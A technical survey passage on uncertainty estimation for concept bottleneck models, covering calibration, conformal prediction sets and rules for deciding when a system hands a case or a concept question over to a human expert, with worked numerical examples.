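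The training method may explain some of this conflict. Penaloza and colleagues trained ProbCBM jointly, whereas its designers train it sequentially, and they did not tune its additional settings. But the measure itself also has a weakness, because the spread of the embedding is separate from the concept's probability. For another photograph, ProbCBM gave a concept a probability of 0% and the maximum uncertainty, and it is unclear whether such a result should trigger a handover. ProbCBM also took twice as long to train as the standard model and had four times as many parameters.

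Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues developed, describe all concepts together. The detector predicts a mean and a covariance matrix for the concepts' logits, which are scores that the function $\sigma(\eta)=1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ turns into probabilities:

$$\eta \sim \mathcal N(\mu(x),\Sigma(x)), \qquad P(c_i=1\mid\eta_i)=\sigma(\eta_i).$$

The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ record which concepts tend to go together. When a person sets the concepts $S$ to the logits $\eta'_S$, the means of the remaining concepts $R$ move to

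$$\bar\mu_R=\mu_R+\Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(\eta'_S-\mu_S).$$

Suppose the logits for "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If a person confirms that the bird is mainly yellow and the system sets that logit to 2, the mean for the crown rises to 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 83% instead of 50%. The variance for the crown falls from 1 to 0.36, so there is less reason to ask the person about it.

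The concept probabilities were also better calibrated. On bird photographs, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was 1.85 percentage points, compared with 2.44 for a standard model. Training and prediction took about as long as usual, but the matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts. A single network produces the matrix, so the covariance does not show whether a second network would make different predictions. If the person answers wrongly, the error spreads to the related concepts.

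Developers can add the covariance to a finished model. In *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) froze an existing model and trained only a small module for the covariance matrix. This took 12 minutes, compared with about two hours for the original model. Averaged over an increasing number of corrections, accuracy on bird species was 96.8% with the module and 95.5% without it. The accuracy of the uncorrected concepts did not change, so the benefit came from making better use of each correction. Switching the module off restores the original predictions, which helps if a regulator has approved the original model. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one dataset.

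### Learned reliability scores

A more direct approach is to train the model to predict its own errors. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, give each concept a score $u$ between 0 and 1 and include the following term in the training loss, where $e$ is 1 if the concept estimate is wrong and 0 if it is right:

$$-e\log u-(1-e)\log(1-u).$$

Wrong estimates are much rarer than right ones, so the loss gives the two groups equal total weight. Under this term alone, the score therefore overstates the risk of error. For example, if 5% of all estimates are wrong, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 5% risk, and a score of 0.9 to about 32%. Developers need to calibrate the score before they use it as a probability of error.

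ReCBM uses the scores to correct doubtful concepts from reliable ones, based on which concepts occur together, imply each other or exclude each other. In a test on white blood cells, Sui and colleagues reversed half of the concept values and set $u$ to 1 by hand for every reversed concept. The model restored concept accuracy to 80% and classified 76% of the cells correctly. This shows how much a model can recover once the wrong concepts are identified, but gives little evidence about whether the learned score would find them. It also suggests that a human could have the easier job of marking a concept as suspect without knowing its true value.

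A learned score also depends on the errors that occurred in training. If a camera fails in a new way, or a laboratory changes its stain, the new errors may look nothing like the old ones.

### How well the measures find errors

A good test would take one wrong and one correct concept estimate at random, many times over, and count how often the wrong one has the higher uncertainty. Guessing would score 50%. The main results from 2025 and 2026 are about errors in the final label instead. Mukherjee and colleagues report the rank correlation $\rho$ between epistemic uncertainty and wrong labels, and for a model with accuracy $a$ this converts to a score of

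$$\frac12+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,a(1-a)}} .$$

| Model | Task | Correlation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | restaurant reviews | 0.121 | 58% |
| ProbCBM | restaurant reviews | 0.156 | 60% |
| Five standard models | restaurant reviews | 0.189 | 62% |
| CREDENCE | restaurant reviews | 0.287 | 68% |
| CREDENCE | emotions in text | 0.071 | 54% |

CREDENCE is better than its competitors on restaurant reviews, but a wrong label still has lower uncertainty than a correct one in about a third of pairs. On emotions, it is barely better than guessing. The heads also have to differ from each other. With five identically configured heads, the correlation on restaurant reviews was 0.087, and twenty varied heads raised it only to 0.318.

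Birds are an easier case. For the five detectors of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, the correlation between the label's uncertainty and its correctness was −0.46, which converts to a score of about 80%. Disagreement about the concepts was strongly correlated with disagreement about the label (0.93).

Errors in the label are an imperfect substitute for errors in the concepts. To check whether their trigger will select the right concepts to ask a human about, developers have to repeat the test with true concept values.

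### Detectors that respond to something else

A more basic objection to all of these measures is that they describe the detector's confidence in its output, but the output may not mean what its name suggests. One example is the detector that labels a blue background as "wings".

A related problem is the reasoning shortcut, in which a model reaches the right labels through concepts with the wrong meanings. Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and developers train its concept detector only on whether the car should stop. The detector could label every red light "pedestrian" and every pedestrian "red light", and the car would still make the right decision every time. The error would show only when the meaning of the concept mattered, for example when a passenger had to confirm the car's detection of a pedestrian.

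Whether an ensemble notices depends on whether its members take the same shortcut. In the synthetic-shapes experiment, when the concept labels had very little weight in training, each training run arrived at its own private code for the concepts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez exposed this with a swap test, in which they connected the detector from run $b$ to the front-end model from run $a$ and measured the loss of accuracy:

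$$\Delta_{b\to a}=\mathrm{Acc}_{a\to a}-\mathrm{Acc}_{b\to a}.$$

The swap lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 20.5%, about what guessing among five classes would achieve. Detectors with such different codes should also disagree about individual concepts, so their epistemic uncertainty would probably serve as a warning. But if the training data lead every run to learn the same shortcut, for example because wings always appear against a blue background, the detectors will agree, the swap will not lower accuracy, and the uncertainty will stay low.

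Comparing the estimates with concept labels may not solve this. On bird photographs, the detectors passed the swap test, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on present and absent cases) was at least 60% for all 112 concepts. But in the usual version of this dataset, all birds of a species have the same concept labels. A detector can therefore get "grey legs" right by recognising the species, even when a branch hides the legs, and neither check would detect this.

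To check whether a detector is responding to a concept or to what usually appears with it, developers can test it on images that separate the two: wings without a blue background, blue backgrounds without wings, and familiar species with their legs covered or recoloured. A person labels what is actually visible in each image, and developers count how many of the detector's confident estimates, say those above 95% or below 5%, are wrong. If many are, no threshold on the detector's uncertainty will bring in a human in time, and the detector needs new training data.

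## Calibrating concept estimates and building conformal sets

If a detector gives "streaks" a probability of 95%, most triggers will let the system act on that estimate. This is safe only if about 95% of such images show streaks, and training does not ensure that. Developers therefore compare the detector's probabilities with labels for images outside the training data, and correct any probabilities that are off. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee of how often its sets of possible values contain the true one.

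### Checking calibration for each concept

Few images receive exactly the same probability, so developers sort them into bins to check a concept's calibration. Here are some invented results for "streaks" in 500 skin images:

| Estimate | Images | Average estimate | Streaks present | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 300 | 6% | 9% | 3 points |
| 20–40% | 60 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 40–60% | 40 | 50% | 40% | 10 |
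| 60–80% | 40 | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| 80–100% | 60 | 95% | 75% | 20 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of images with the concept in each bin against the bin's average estimate. For a calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the points on the right fall well below it, so the detector is overconfident when it gives high estimates for streaks.

The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of images in each bin:

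$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{\ell}\frac{n_\ell}{n}\,\big|\text{share present}_\ell-\text{average estimate}_\ell\big| .$$

The average gap in the table is 6.6 percentage points, but 300 easy images without streaks dominate that average. The estimates above 80%, on which the system would act alone, are off by 20 points. Most concepts are absent from most images, so the average often understates larger errors in this way, and developers should check the individual bins as well. Small bins are noisy, however, and with 40 images a gap of 10 points can easily be due to chance.

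Pooling the concepts can hide calibration errors completely. Suppose a detector assigns 80% probability to "dots" and to "streaks" equally often, and dots are present in 95% of those cases and streaks in 65%. The pooled frequency is 80%, which looks perfectly calibrated, although the estimate for each concept is off by 15 points.

A detector can also be well calibrated without being useful. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always returns the overall frequency. In the table, 126 of the 500 images show streaks, so a detector that always returned 25% would be almost perfectly calibrated. But every image would have the same uncertainty, so a trigger could not use it to select the images that need a human.

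### Repairing the probabilities

The two usual repairs leave the detector as it is and adjust its logit $z$, the score behind the probability:

$$p_{\text{temperature}}=\sigma(z/T),\qquad p_{\text{Platt}}=\sigma(az+b).$$

Developers choose $T$, or $a$ and $b$, to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out images, so that the adjusted probabilities fit the images' labels as well as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the shift $b$.

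For a single concept, temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence but cannot correct a detector that leans towards "present". A temperature of 2 turns 95% into 81%, for example, but 50% stays at 50% whatever the temperature. Platt scaling can correct this lean because it includes a shift. With $a=0.6$ and $b=-0.5$, the five average estimates in the table become 10%, 27%, 38%, 50% and 78%, close to the observed 9%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 75%.

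Calibration changes which images reach a human. The images with about an even chance of having streaks were those the detector had rated at about 70%. If the system had referred images with raw estimates near 50%, the expert would have reviewed mostly images without streaks, while the system handled the most uncertain ones alone.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues fit a separate $a$ and $b$ for each concept on validation data and freeze the rest of the model. They write that this leaves concept accuracy on the validation data unchanged, but that is true only if the shift moves no estimate across 50%. In the example, the shift changes every raw estimate between 50% and about 70% from "present" to "absent". The label can also change, because the front-end model receives different numbers.

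Calibrating each concept's detector separately also makes the concepts comparable. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that the confidences of whole models can be compared once each model is calibrated, and the same reasoning applies to detectors. If 70% means the same for "dots" as for "streaks", a handover trigger can compare the two. The paper also found that calibration fitted on validation data carried over to test data, as one would expect when both come from the same distribution.

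When a concept is rare, developers may leave out many of the images without it during training, which inflates the detector's probabilities. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) tested Platt scaling as a correction in simulations. When the method received raw probabilities instead of logits, it severely underestimated the probabilities of the most likely cases, even with a million calibration cases. Using logits largely solved the problem.

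A concept's probabilities can be calibrated overall but badly off for one group of images, such as those from a particular clinic. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires the probabilities to be calibrated within many groups at once. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, in recent experiments, Platt and temperature scaling can compete with methods designed for multicalibration, although only the specialised methods come with guarantees. Fitting a separate correction for each group is another option, but it needs more labelled data and may overfit.

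### Split conformal prediction for one concept

Platt scaling depends on the curve having roughly the right shape, but split conformal prediction does not. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the general method. For the concept "streaks", with 99 calibration cases and an error level of $\alpha=0.1$, it works as follows.

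1. Take 99 images that played no part in training, and have a person record whether each shows streaks.
2. Give each image the score $s = 1-p(\text{true value})$. If the detector's estimate is 0.8, the score is 0.2 when streaks are present and 0.8 when they are absent.
3. Sort the scores and find the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)=100\times0.9=90$. Call this 90th smallest score $q$.
4. For a new image, put every value with a probability of at least $1-q$ into the prediction set.

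Suppose $q=0.62$. Then the set includes "present" if the estimate is at least 0.38, and "absent" if the estimate is at most 0.62. If the estimate is between 0.38 and 0.62, the set contains both values, so the system asks a human. Outside that range, the set contains one value, and the system acts on that value.

Now suppose the detector is better and $q=0.30$. "Present" needs an estimate of at least 0.70 and "absent" an estimate of at most 0.30, so an estimate of 0.6 yields an empty set. Streaks are either present or absent, so an empty set is always wrong. It means neither value reached the required probability, and the sensible response is again to ask.

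A single threshold $q$ cannot produce both kinds of doubtful set. If $q$ is above 0.5, some sets may hold both values but none are empty. If it is below 0.5, some sets may be empty but none hold both values. At an error level of 0.1, the threshold falls below 0.5 when the detector favours the true value in at least 90 of the 99 calibration cases. Many detectors are that good. Koh and colleagues' detectors, for example, were wrong about only 3% of bird concepts on ordinary photographs. With such a detector, a handover trigger that fires only when a set holds both values will typically never fire at this error level.

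For one yes-or-no concept, the conformal method therefore amounts to a threshold on the probability. It ranks the images exactly as the distance from 50% does, but adds a principled way to choose the threshold. Temperature scaling beforehand does not change the sets, because it preserves the order of the scores. Platt scaling does change them, because it moves the centre of the doubtful range, and developers should fit it on images other than the 99.

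### The guarantee and its limits

The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{true value in the set})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

so set coverage is between 90% and 91% here. The argument is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of them it is no larger than $q$. (The upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal.) The quality of the detector plays no role. A detector that always answers 50% has $q=0.5$, every set holds both values, and the system keeps its guarantee by asking about every image.

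The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration cases and the new case carries no information. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, as do consecutive camera frames from a moving robot.

Set coverage is an average over all cases, so it may be far too low for the cases that matter. Suppose that 9 of the 99 calibration images show streaks, and that a detector gives every image a 5% probability of showing them. The 90 images without streaks have a score of 0.05, so $q=0.05$ and every set contains only "absent". Set coverage is about 91%, which meets the target, but the system misses every streak and never hands over to a human.

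One remedy is class-conditional conformal prediction, which computes one threshold from the images with streaks and another from those without. With the same useless detector, it puts both values into every set, so every image goes to a human. At an error level of 0.1, it needs at least nine calibration images of each kind. If only 2% of images show streaks, finding nine of them means labelling about 450 images.

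The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, and a developer has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the set coverage that a particular sample produces:

$$\mathrm{Beta}(n+1-l,\;l),\qquad l=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor .$$

With 99 calibration cases, the true set coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of developers who followed the procedure correctly would get a true coverage below 85%, and they couldn't detect this from the calibration data. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

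### Errors where the system acts alone

A person who relies on the system will mostly want to know how often it is wrong when it doesn't ask a human. Set coverage doesn't measure this, because sets with both values always contain the true one and count as successes. If 20% of the sets hold both values and 80% hold one, all the errors fall among the single-valued sets. With 90% set coverage, the error rate among those sets is then $10/80 = 12.5\%$.

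In general, let $m$ be the share of all sets that miss the true value, $e$ the share that are empty and $s$ the share with a single value. Then

$$\text{error rate among single-valued sets}=\frac{m-e}{s}.$$

| Both values | Empty | Single value | Errors among single-valued sets at 90% set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 25% |
| 0% | 8% | 92% | 2.2% |

Very different systems can therefore meet the same guarantee. In the second row, the system asks about most images and is still wrong about a quarter of the others. In the third row, it asks about 8% and is seldom wrong about the rest, because most of the permitted errors are empty sets.

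*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticises several publications that keep only the single-valued sets to raise accuracy. It calls this an incorrect use of conformal prediction, because the method does not control accuracy on those sets. It recommends selective prediction instead, where a developer can set the threshold for a chosen accuracy. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) is more favourable to using single-valued sets. It derives their error rate for yes-or-no problems and estimates it from the numbers of empty and single-valued sets. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can estimate this error rate even though the conformal guarantee does not usefully limit it.

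Angelopoulos and Bates recommend computing coverage separately for each set size, which shows the problem directly. In the first row of the table, coverage would be 100% for sets with both values and 87.5% for single-valued sets. For a handover system, the single-valued figure is the one to report, separately for each concept.

Concepts with more than two values, such as wing colour, leave more room for improvement. Two conformal methods can have the same set coverage while one narrows the colour down to a single value more often. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a score designed to produce more single-valued sets without making the others much larger. This would reduce the number of questions, but the error rate among the single-valued sets still needs a separate check.

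### Many concepts at once

The dataset of bird photographs has 112 concepts. If a developer builds a separate 90% set for each concept, an average of up to about 11 sets per photograph will miss the true value. A Bonferroni correction limits the chance that any set misses by dividing the permitted error among the concepts. For a 90% chance that every set is right, each concept gets an error level of $0.1/112$, or about 0.0009. The correction works however the concepts are related.

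Splitting a 10% error rate across 112 concepts takes a lot of calibration data. The threshold is the score at position $(n+1)(1-0.1/112)$, counting from the lowest, which exists only if $n$ is at least 1,119. With fewer cases, every set has to contain both values, present and absent. With exactly 1,119, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration data, so one wrong label can determine it. Suppose someone marked a white belly as absent when the detector had correctly rated it 98% likely to be present. That case scores 0.98, and if no other score is higher, every estimate between 2% and 98% produces a set with both values and leads to a question.

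A handover system rarely needs all 112 concepts to be right. If an audit shows that only five of them affect the decision, a joint guarantee for those five needs just 49 calibration cases.

Another way to avoid the correction is to score the whole list of concepts at once. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. In its simplest form, the score adds up the differences between the estimates and the true values over all concepts, so each image has one score and there is one threshold, regardless of the number of concepts. At an error level of 0.1, the sets missed the true concept in 9.4% of handwritten digits and 9.1% of photographs. But each image had exactly one true concept, such as "this is a 4", so the experiment was close to ordinary classification and does not show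 how large the sets become when dozens of concepts can be present together.

Qian and colleagues also state a guarantee for the label. Their label set contains every label that the front-end model gives for some list of concept values close enough to the estimates. For the guarantee to hold, the front-end model must also turn true concepts into the true label. A model that always answers "zebra" would produce the set {zebra} for a picture of an elephant, even if all the concepts were right.

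### Sets that agree with the rules

The newest of these proposals makes that condition explicit. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, consider models whose front-end model consists of known logical rules. They set three requirements:

- consistency, so that the concepts and labels in the sets agree with the rules;
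- set coverage for both the concepts and the label;
- conciseness, because a long list of possibilities is of little use to anyone.

Bortolotti and colleagues' method, COCOCO, starts with two ordinary conformal sets, one for the label and one for combinations of concept values. It removes every combination that implies a label outside the label set, and every label that no combination in the concept set implies. They prove that one pass is enough to make the two sets consistent, and that it removes no more than is needed to do so.

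One task in the COCOCO paper uses chest x-rays with four possible findings: fracture, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), airspace opacity and nodule. The label is a severity level equal to the number of findings. Suppose the concept set rules out fracture and pneumothorax, confirms opacity and leaves the nodule uncertain. The two remaining combinations are opacity alone, with severity 1, and opacity with a nodule, with severity 2. If the label set contains severities 0 and 1, COCOCO removes the combination with the nodule because severity 2 is not in the label set. It also removes severity 0 because neither combination implies it. The nodule is then ruled out, so the system doesn't need to ask about it.

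But this step uses no new evidence from the x-ray, since the label set and the concept set come from the same detector. If the label set wrongly leaves out severity 2, the method deletes the true combination of concepts. The guarantee is therefore weaker. With error levels $\alpha$ for the label and $\beta$ for the concepts, both final sets have a set coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\beta$, so two 90% sets give a guarantee of only 80%.

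Bortolotti and colleagues compared COCOCO with an earlier method that applies the rules to the label set and leaves the concept set unchanged. Both methods used error levels of 0.1 and produced identical label sets.

| Task | Possible combinations | Average in concept set, earlier method | Average, COCOCO | Concept set coverage, earlier method | Concept set coverage, COCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
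| Chest x-rays | 16 | 5.3 | 2.9 | 91% | 83% |
| Animals and vehicles | 128 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 92% | 84% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.1 | 53.5 | 90% | 83% |
| Pairs of digits | 100 | 100 | 12.1 | 100% | 90% |

The sets shrink, and set coverage falls by 7 to 10 points but stays above the guaranteed level. Whether this is a good trade depends on how burdensome each question is. For the x-rays, the system would have fewer findings to ask about, but the true combination would be missing from 17% of the sets instead of 9%. The model without conformal sets was much worse than either, since its most likely combination was entirely correct for only 47% of the x-rays and 18% of the reviews.

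The digit task is an example of a reasoning shortcut. The model had to add two handwritten digits and received no labels for the digits themselves. Its best guess was right for 72% of the sums but only 13% of the digit pairs. The conformal concept sets contained all 100 possible pairs, correctly indicating that the digit estimates were unreliable. COCOCO reduced the sets to 12 pairs by keeping only those that add up to a sum in the label set. Conformal sets can therefore reveal that a detector's outputs don't correspond to the concepts they are named after, provided that someone supplies true concept values for the calibration cases.

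The guarantee weakens further if the rules are incomplete. For the animals and vehicles, the listed concepts cannot separate cars from trucks or dogs from horses, so true concepts lead to the right label only 80% of the time. The guaranteed coverage of the label set is then $0.9\times0.8-0.1=62\%$, although the observed coverage was 89%. A standard concept bottleneck model learns its front-end model from data, so its developers would have to estimate how often true concepts lead to the right label. Bortolotti and colleagues leave such models to future work.

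A variant lets the user limit the size of the sets instead of choosing the error levels. It replaces the ranking of scores with e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 for the true value, so the true value gets an e-value of 10 or more at most 10% of the time. For the x-rays, the limits were an average of two severity levels and five combinations of findings. The resulting sets averaged 1.8 severity levels and 3.6 combinations, with a set coverage of 91% and 89%. The guaranteed coverage was 82% and 77% for the two starting sets, but only $1-0.18-0.23=59\%$ after the rules were applied.

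The method can average the e-values of several concepts without a Bonferroni correction, so the guarantee does not weaken as the number of concepts grows. The sets may still become very large. With 112 concepts and an error level of 0.1, the method rejects a combination only if its e-values add up to at least 1,120, so one clearly wrong concept will seldom be enough to reject it.

### Guarantees that leave out the concepts

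Some methods use concepts to build prediction sets without guaranteeing anything about the concepts themselves. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) gives each label a prototype, a list of the concepts that should be present or absent. A label's score is the total distance between the concept estimates and its prototype, and the prediction set contains every label whose prototype is close enough. If no prototype is close enough, the set is empty and the model rejects the image.

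The distance is a sum over concepts, so a person can see which ones contribute most to the doubt. For example, an estimate of 0.5 for one concept adds 0.5 to the distance from any prototype. These contributions are a reasonable hint about what to ask, but the guarantee covers only the label.

The results on bird photographs also show that the guarantee can fail in practice. The error level was 0.05, so at least 95% of the sets should have contained the true species, but 53.3% were empty. The reported accuracy of 95% can therefore apply only to the non-empty sets, which puts coverage over all photographs at about 44%. Zhang and colleagues mention that the model was much less accurate on the test photographs than on the training photographs. If the calibration photographs resembled the training data more closely than the test photographs did, they were not exchangeable with the test photographs,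 which would explain the failure. On skin lesions no set was empty, but the average set contained 3.4 of the five possible diagnoses.

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) applies conformal methods to the training data. A language model lists concepts for each label, and an object detector searches for them in the images. Concepts detected with confidence above a threshold become concept labels. The threshold is set by conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss rather than the share of sets that miss the true value. Li and Huai limit three losses, which measure whether the selected concepts are specific to the label, represent the full list of candidates, and differ from each other.

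None of these losses compares a concept with a person's judgment of the image. All three fall as more concepts are kept, so the guarantee prevents the filter from discarding too many concepts but doesn't limit how many absent ones it keeps. A handover trigger therefore cannot rely on this guarantee, although the method slightly improved accuracy on bird species, to 75.5% from 74.4% for the best competitor.

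For a developer choosing among the four proposals, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Proposal | Guarantee on concepts | Guarantee on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | yes, for the whole list of concepts | stated, but needs a front-end model that is right whenever the concepts are |
| Zhang and colleagues | none | yes |
| Li and Huai | on three average losses, not on whether a concept is present | none |
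| Bortolotti and colleagues | yes, at $1-\alpha-\beta$ | yes, at $1-\alpha-\beta$ if the rules are correct and complete |

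## Choosing when to ask and which concept to ask about

Once its concept probabilities are calibrated, a system needs one rule for when to ask a human and another for which concept to ask about. Asking about the concept with the most uncertain estimate often works better than picking one at random, but it can take up an expert's time with concepts that don't affect the decision.

### The accuracy-automation curve

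In selective prediction, a model decides a case only if it is confident enough. Suppose a model estimates the probability of melanoma for 100 skin lesions. The estimate is below 10% or above 90% for 60 of them, and the model classifies 57 of these correctly. It would classify only 28 of the other 40 correctly. If it decides every case, its automation rate is 100% and its accuracy is 85%. If it abstains on the 40 doubtful lesions, its automation rate falls to 60%, but its accuracy on the cases it decides, called selective accuracy, rises to 95%. Each confidence threshold gives one point on the accuracy-automation curve, and the developer picks the highest automation rate that still meets the accuracy target.

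Joren and colleagues describe the threshold by a number $\tau$ between 0 and 0.5. If the model gives melanoma a probability of $p$, it answers "no melanoma" when $p<\tau$, "melanoma" when $p>1-\tau$, and abstains in between. If $p$ is calibrated, selective accuracy is at least $1-\tau$, because each answer the model gives has at least that probability of being right.

This bound is conservative, since most decided cases usually lie well beyond the threshold. A developer who needs 95% accuracy on average can often choose a $\tau$ above 0.05, after checking the accuracy on held-out labelled cases. The same check is essential when the final output is not calibrated, which can happen even if every concept is calibrated.

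### Uncertainty that cannot change the decision

Suppose a detector gives "streaks" a probability of 50%, and the front-end model would put melanoma at 97% with streaks and 94% without. At $\tau=0.1$ the system classifies the lesion as melanoma either way, so asking about streaks is pointless even though the concept is as uncertain as it can be.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this observation into a measure, boundary regret. Let $b$ be the system's belief before it hears from the human, $b'$ its belief afterwards, and $a$ the best action under $b$. Boundary regret is the loss from sticking with $a$:

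$$\text{value of the best action under } b' \;-\; \text{value of } a \text{ under } b'.$$

The value of consulting the human provably equals the expected boundary regret. Averaged over the human's possible answers, the new beliefs equal the old one, so the expected value of the old action stays the same and the only benefit comes from switching to a better action. If no possible answer would lead to a switch, the consultation has no value, however much it improves the probabilities.

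They tested this with a chest x-ray classifier and five radiologists, who judged whether each of five conditions was present. When both kinds of error counted equally, a reviewer who could look at 100 of every 1,000 images added 88 correct decisions if the system chose the images by boundary regret, 74 if it chose the most uncertain ones, and 39 if it chose at random.

Shah and colleagues then changed only how bad each type of error was. When missing a condition was five times as bad as a false alarm, it was best to act at any probability above 1/6, but uncertainty still peaked at 1/2. Choosing images by boundary regret now gained 30% more than choosing the most uncertain ones. When false alarms were five times as bad, the boundary moved to 5/6, near which the classifier made few predictions. Reviewing the most uncertain images then gained nothing, and no other practical method gained much.

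A simpler rule did nearly as well when some errors mattered more than others. It sends the radiologist the images whose probability is closest to the decision boundary, without predicting what the radiologist will say. A developer with little data on the experts could reasonably start with this rule.

### From concept probabilities to a question

Joren and colleagues apply the same idea to single concepts. Their method, the conceptual safeguard, starts from the averaged output of the front-end model, as in the earlier melanoma example. With $q_k$ as the probability of concept $k$ and $f(c)$ as the front-end model's output for the combination $c$ of concept values, this average is

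$$\bar f(q)=\sum_{c\in\{0,1\}^m} f(c)\prod_{k=1}^{m} q_k^{\,c_k}(1-q_k)^{1-c_k}.$$

With $m$ concepts there are $2^m$ combinations. Averaging over all of them is manageable for 17 concepts but not for 112, so the suggested approach for long lists is to average over a random sample.

If the averaged output lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, the system abstains and looks for a useful question. An answer about concept $k$ moves the output to $\bar f_{k=1}$ with probability $q_k$ and to $\bar f_{k=0}$ with probability $1-q_k$. The gain is the variance of these two possible outputs:

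$$\text{Gain}_k=q_k(1-q_k)\,\big(\bar f_{k=1}-\bar f_{k=0}\big)^2.$$

The first part measures how uncertain the concept is, and the squared difference measures how much the answer matters. If either is zero, there is no reason to ask.

Take a lesion with two relevant concepts, streaks (70%) and a bluish-white veil (30%), and a threshold of $\tau=0.1$. These invented numbers describe the front-end model:

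| Streaks | Veil | Probability of the combination | Output for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| present | absent | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| absent | present | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| present | present | 0.21 | 0.95 |

The averaged output is 0.549, so the model abstains. Both concepts have a variance of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, which means that uncertainty alone cannot choose between them. But an answer about streaks moves the output to 0.705 or 0.185, and an answer about the veil moves it to 0.815 or 0.435. The gains are

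$$0.21\times(0.705-0.185)^2\approx0.057,\qquad 0.21\times(0.815-0.435)^2\approx0.030,$$

so the system asks about streaks. If they are present, the output rises to 0.705, which is still too uncertain, and the system asks about the veil. If that is present too, the output is 0.95 and the model decides. If not, the output is 0.60, and a human takes over the whole case.

If the streaks are absent, the second answer leads to 0.05 or 0.50. Overall, asking two questions settles the case 42% of the time, and in the other 58% a person answers both questions and still has to make the diagnosis.

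No single answer can settle this lesion, because all four possible outputs after one question lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A rule that asked only when the next answer might settle the case would therefore never ask a first question. The gain avoids this problem because it counts any change in the output, but this includes changes that cannot lead to a decision. For example, if the output with both concepts present were 0.85 instead of 0.95, asking about the veil after finding streaks could not settle the case.

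The system can guard against this with little computation by checking the most extreme outputs that the remaining answers could produce, and handing over the whole case if none lies outside the abstention range. For a logistic regression, the usual front-end model in these experiments, this takes two evaluations. One sets every open concept to the value that raises the output, and the other sets every open concept to the value that lowers it.

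### When the independence assumptions fail

The averaging formula assumes that the image adds no information about the label once the concepts are known. This assumption fails when the list of concepts is incomplete, as with the cartoon robots. The decision can then be wrong even if every concept is answered correctly.

The formula also treats the concepts as independent given the image. For two concepts, the resulting error is exactly

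$$\big[f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)\big]\times\text{covariance of the two concepts}.$$

In the lesion example the bracket is only −0.10, so the averaged output would stay between 0.540 and 0.570 however strongly streaks and veil were related. The error can be much larger for a rule that requires both concepts. If each has a probability of 50%, assuming independence gives 25% for the pair, but the true probability could be anywhere between 0% and 50%.

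Joren and colleagues' skin data violate the assumption because the researchers split seven annotations with several possible values into 17 yes-or-no concepts. Two values of the same annotation, such as regular and irregular streaks, exclude each other, but the formula gives some weight to both being present. It also leaves the probability of "irregular" unchanged after an expert has confirmed "regular", so the system may ask a question the expert has already answered.

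Models that learn how concepts are related, such as the stochastic concept bottleneck models described earlier, can avoid such questions. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests this ability directly by correcting 20 concepts and measuring how well the model then predicts the rest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, its model did best on this measure no matter how many concept labels were missing from the training data. But with few labels, a simpler model caught up in final accuracy after 50 corrections.

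### Results of conceptual safeguards

Joren and colleagues compared automation rates on several tasks with a confirmation budget of 20%, which limits how much the experts may check. They used recorded labels in place of the experts' answers, so every answer was correct.

| Task | $\tau$ | Model without concepts | Concepts, no averaging | Concepts, averaging | Random questions, no averaging | Questions chosen by gain, averaging |
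|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Skin cancer | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Flycatchers | 0.05 | 0% | 26.9% | 0% | 46.2% | 84.6% |
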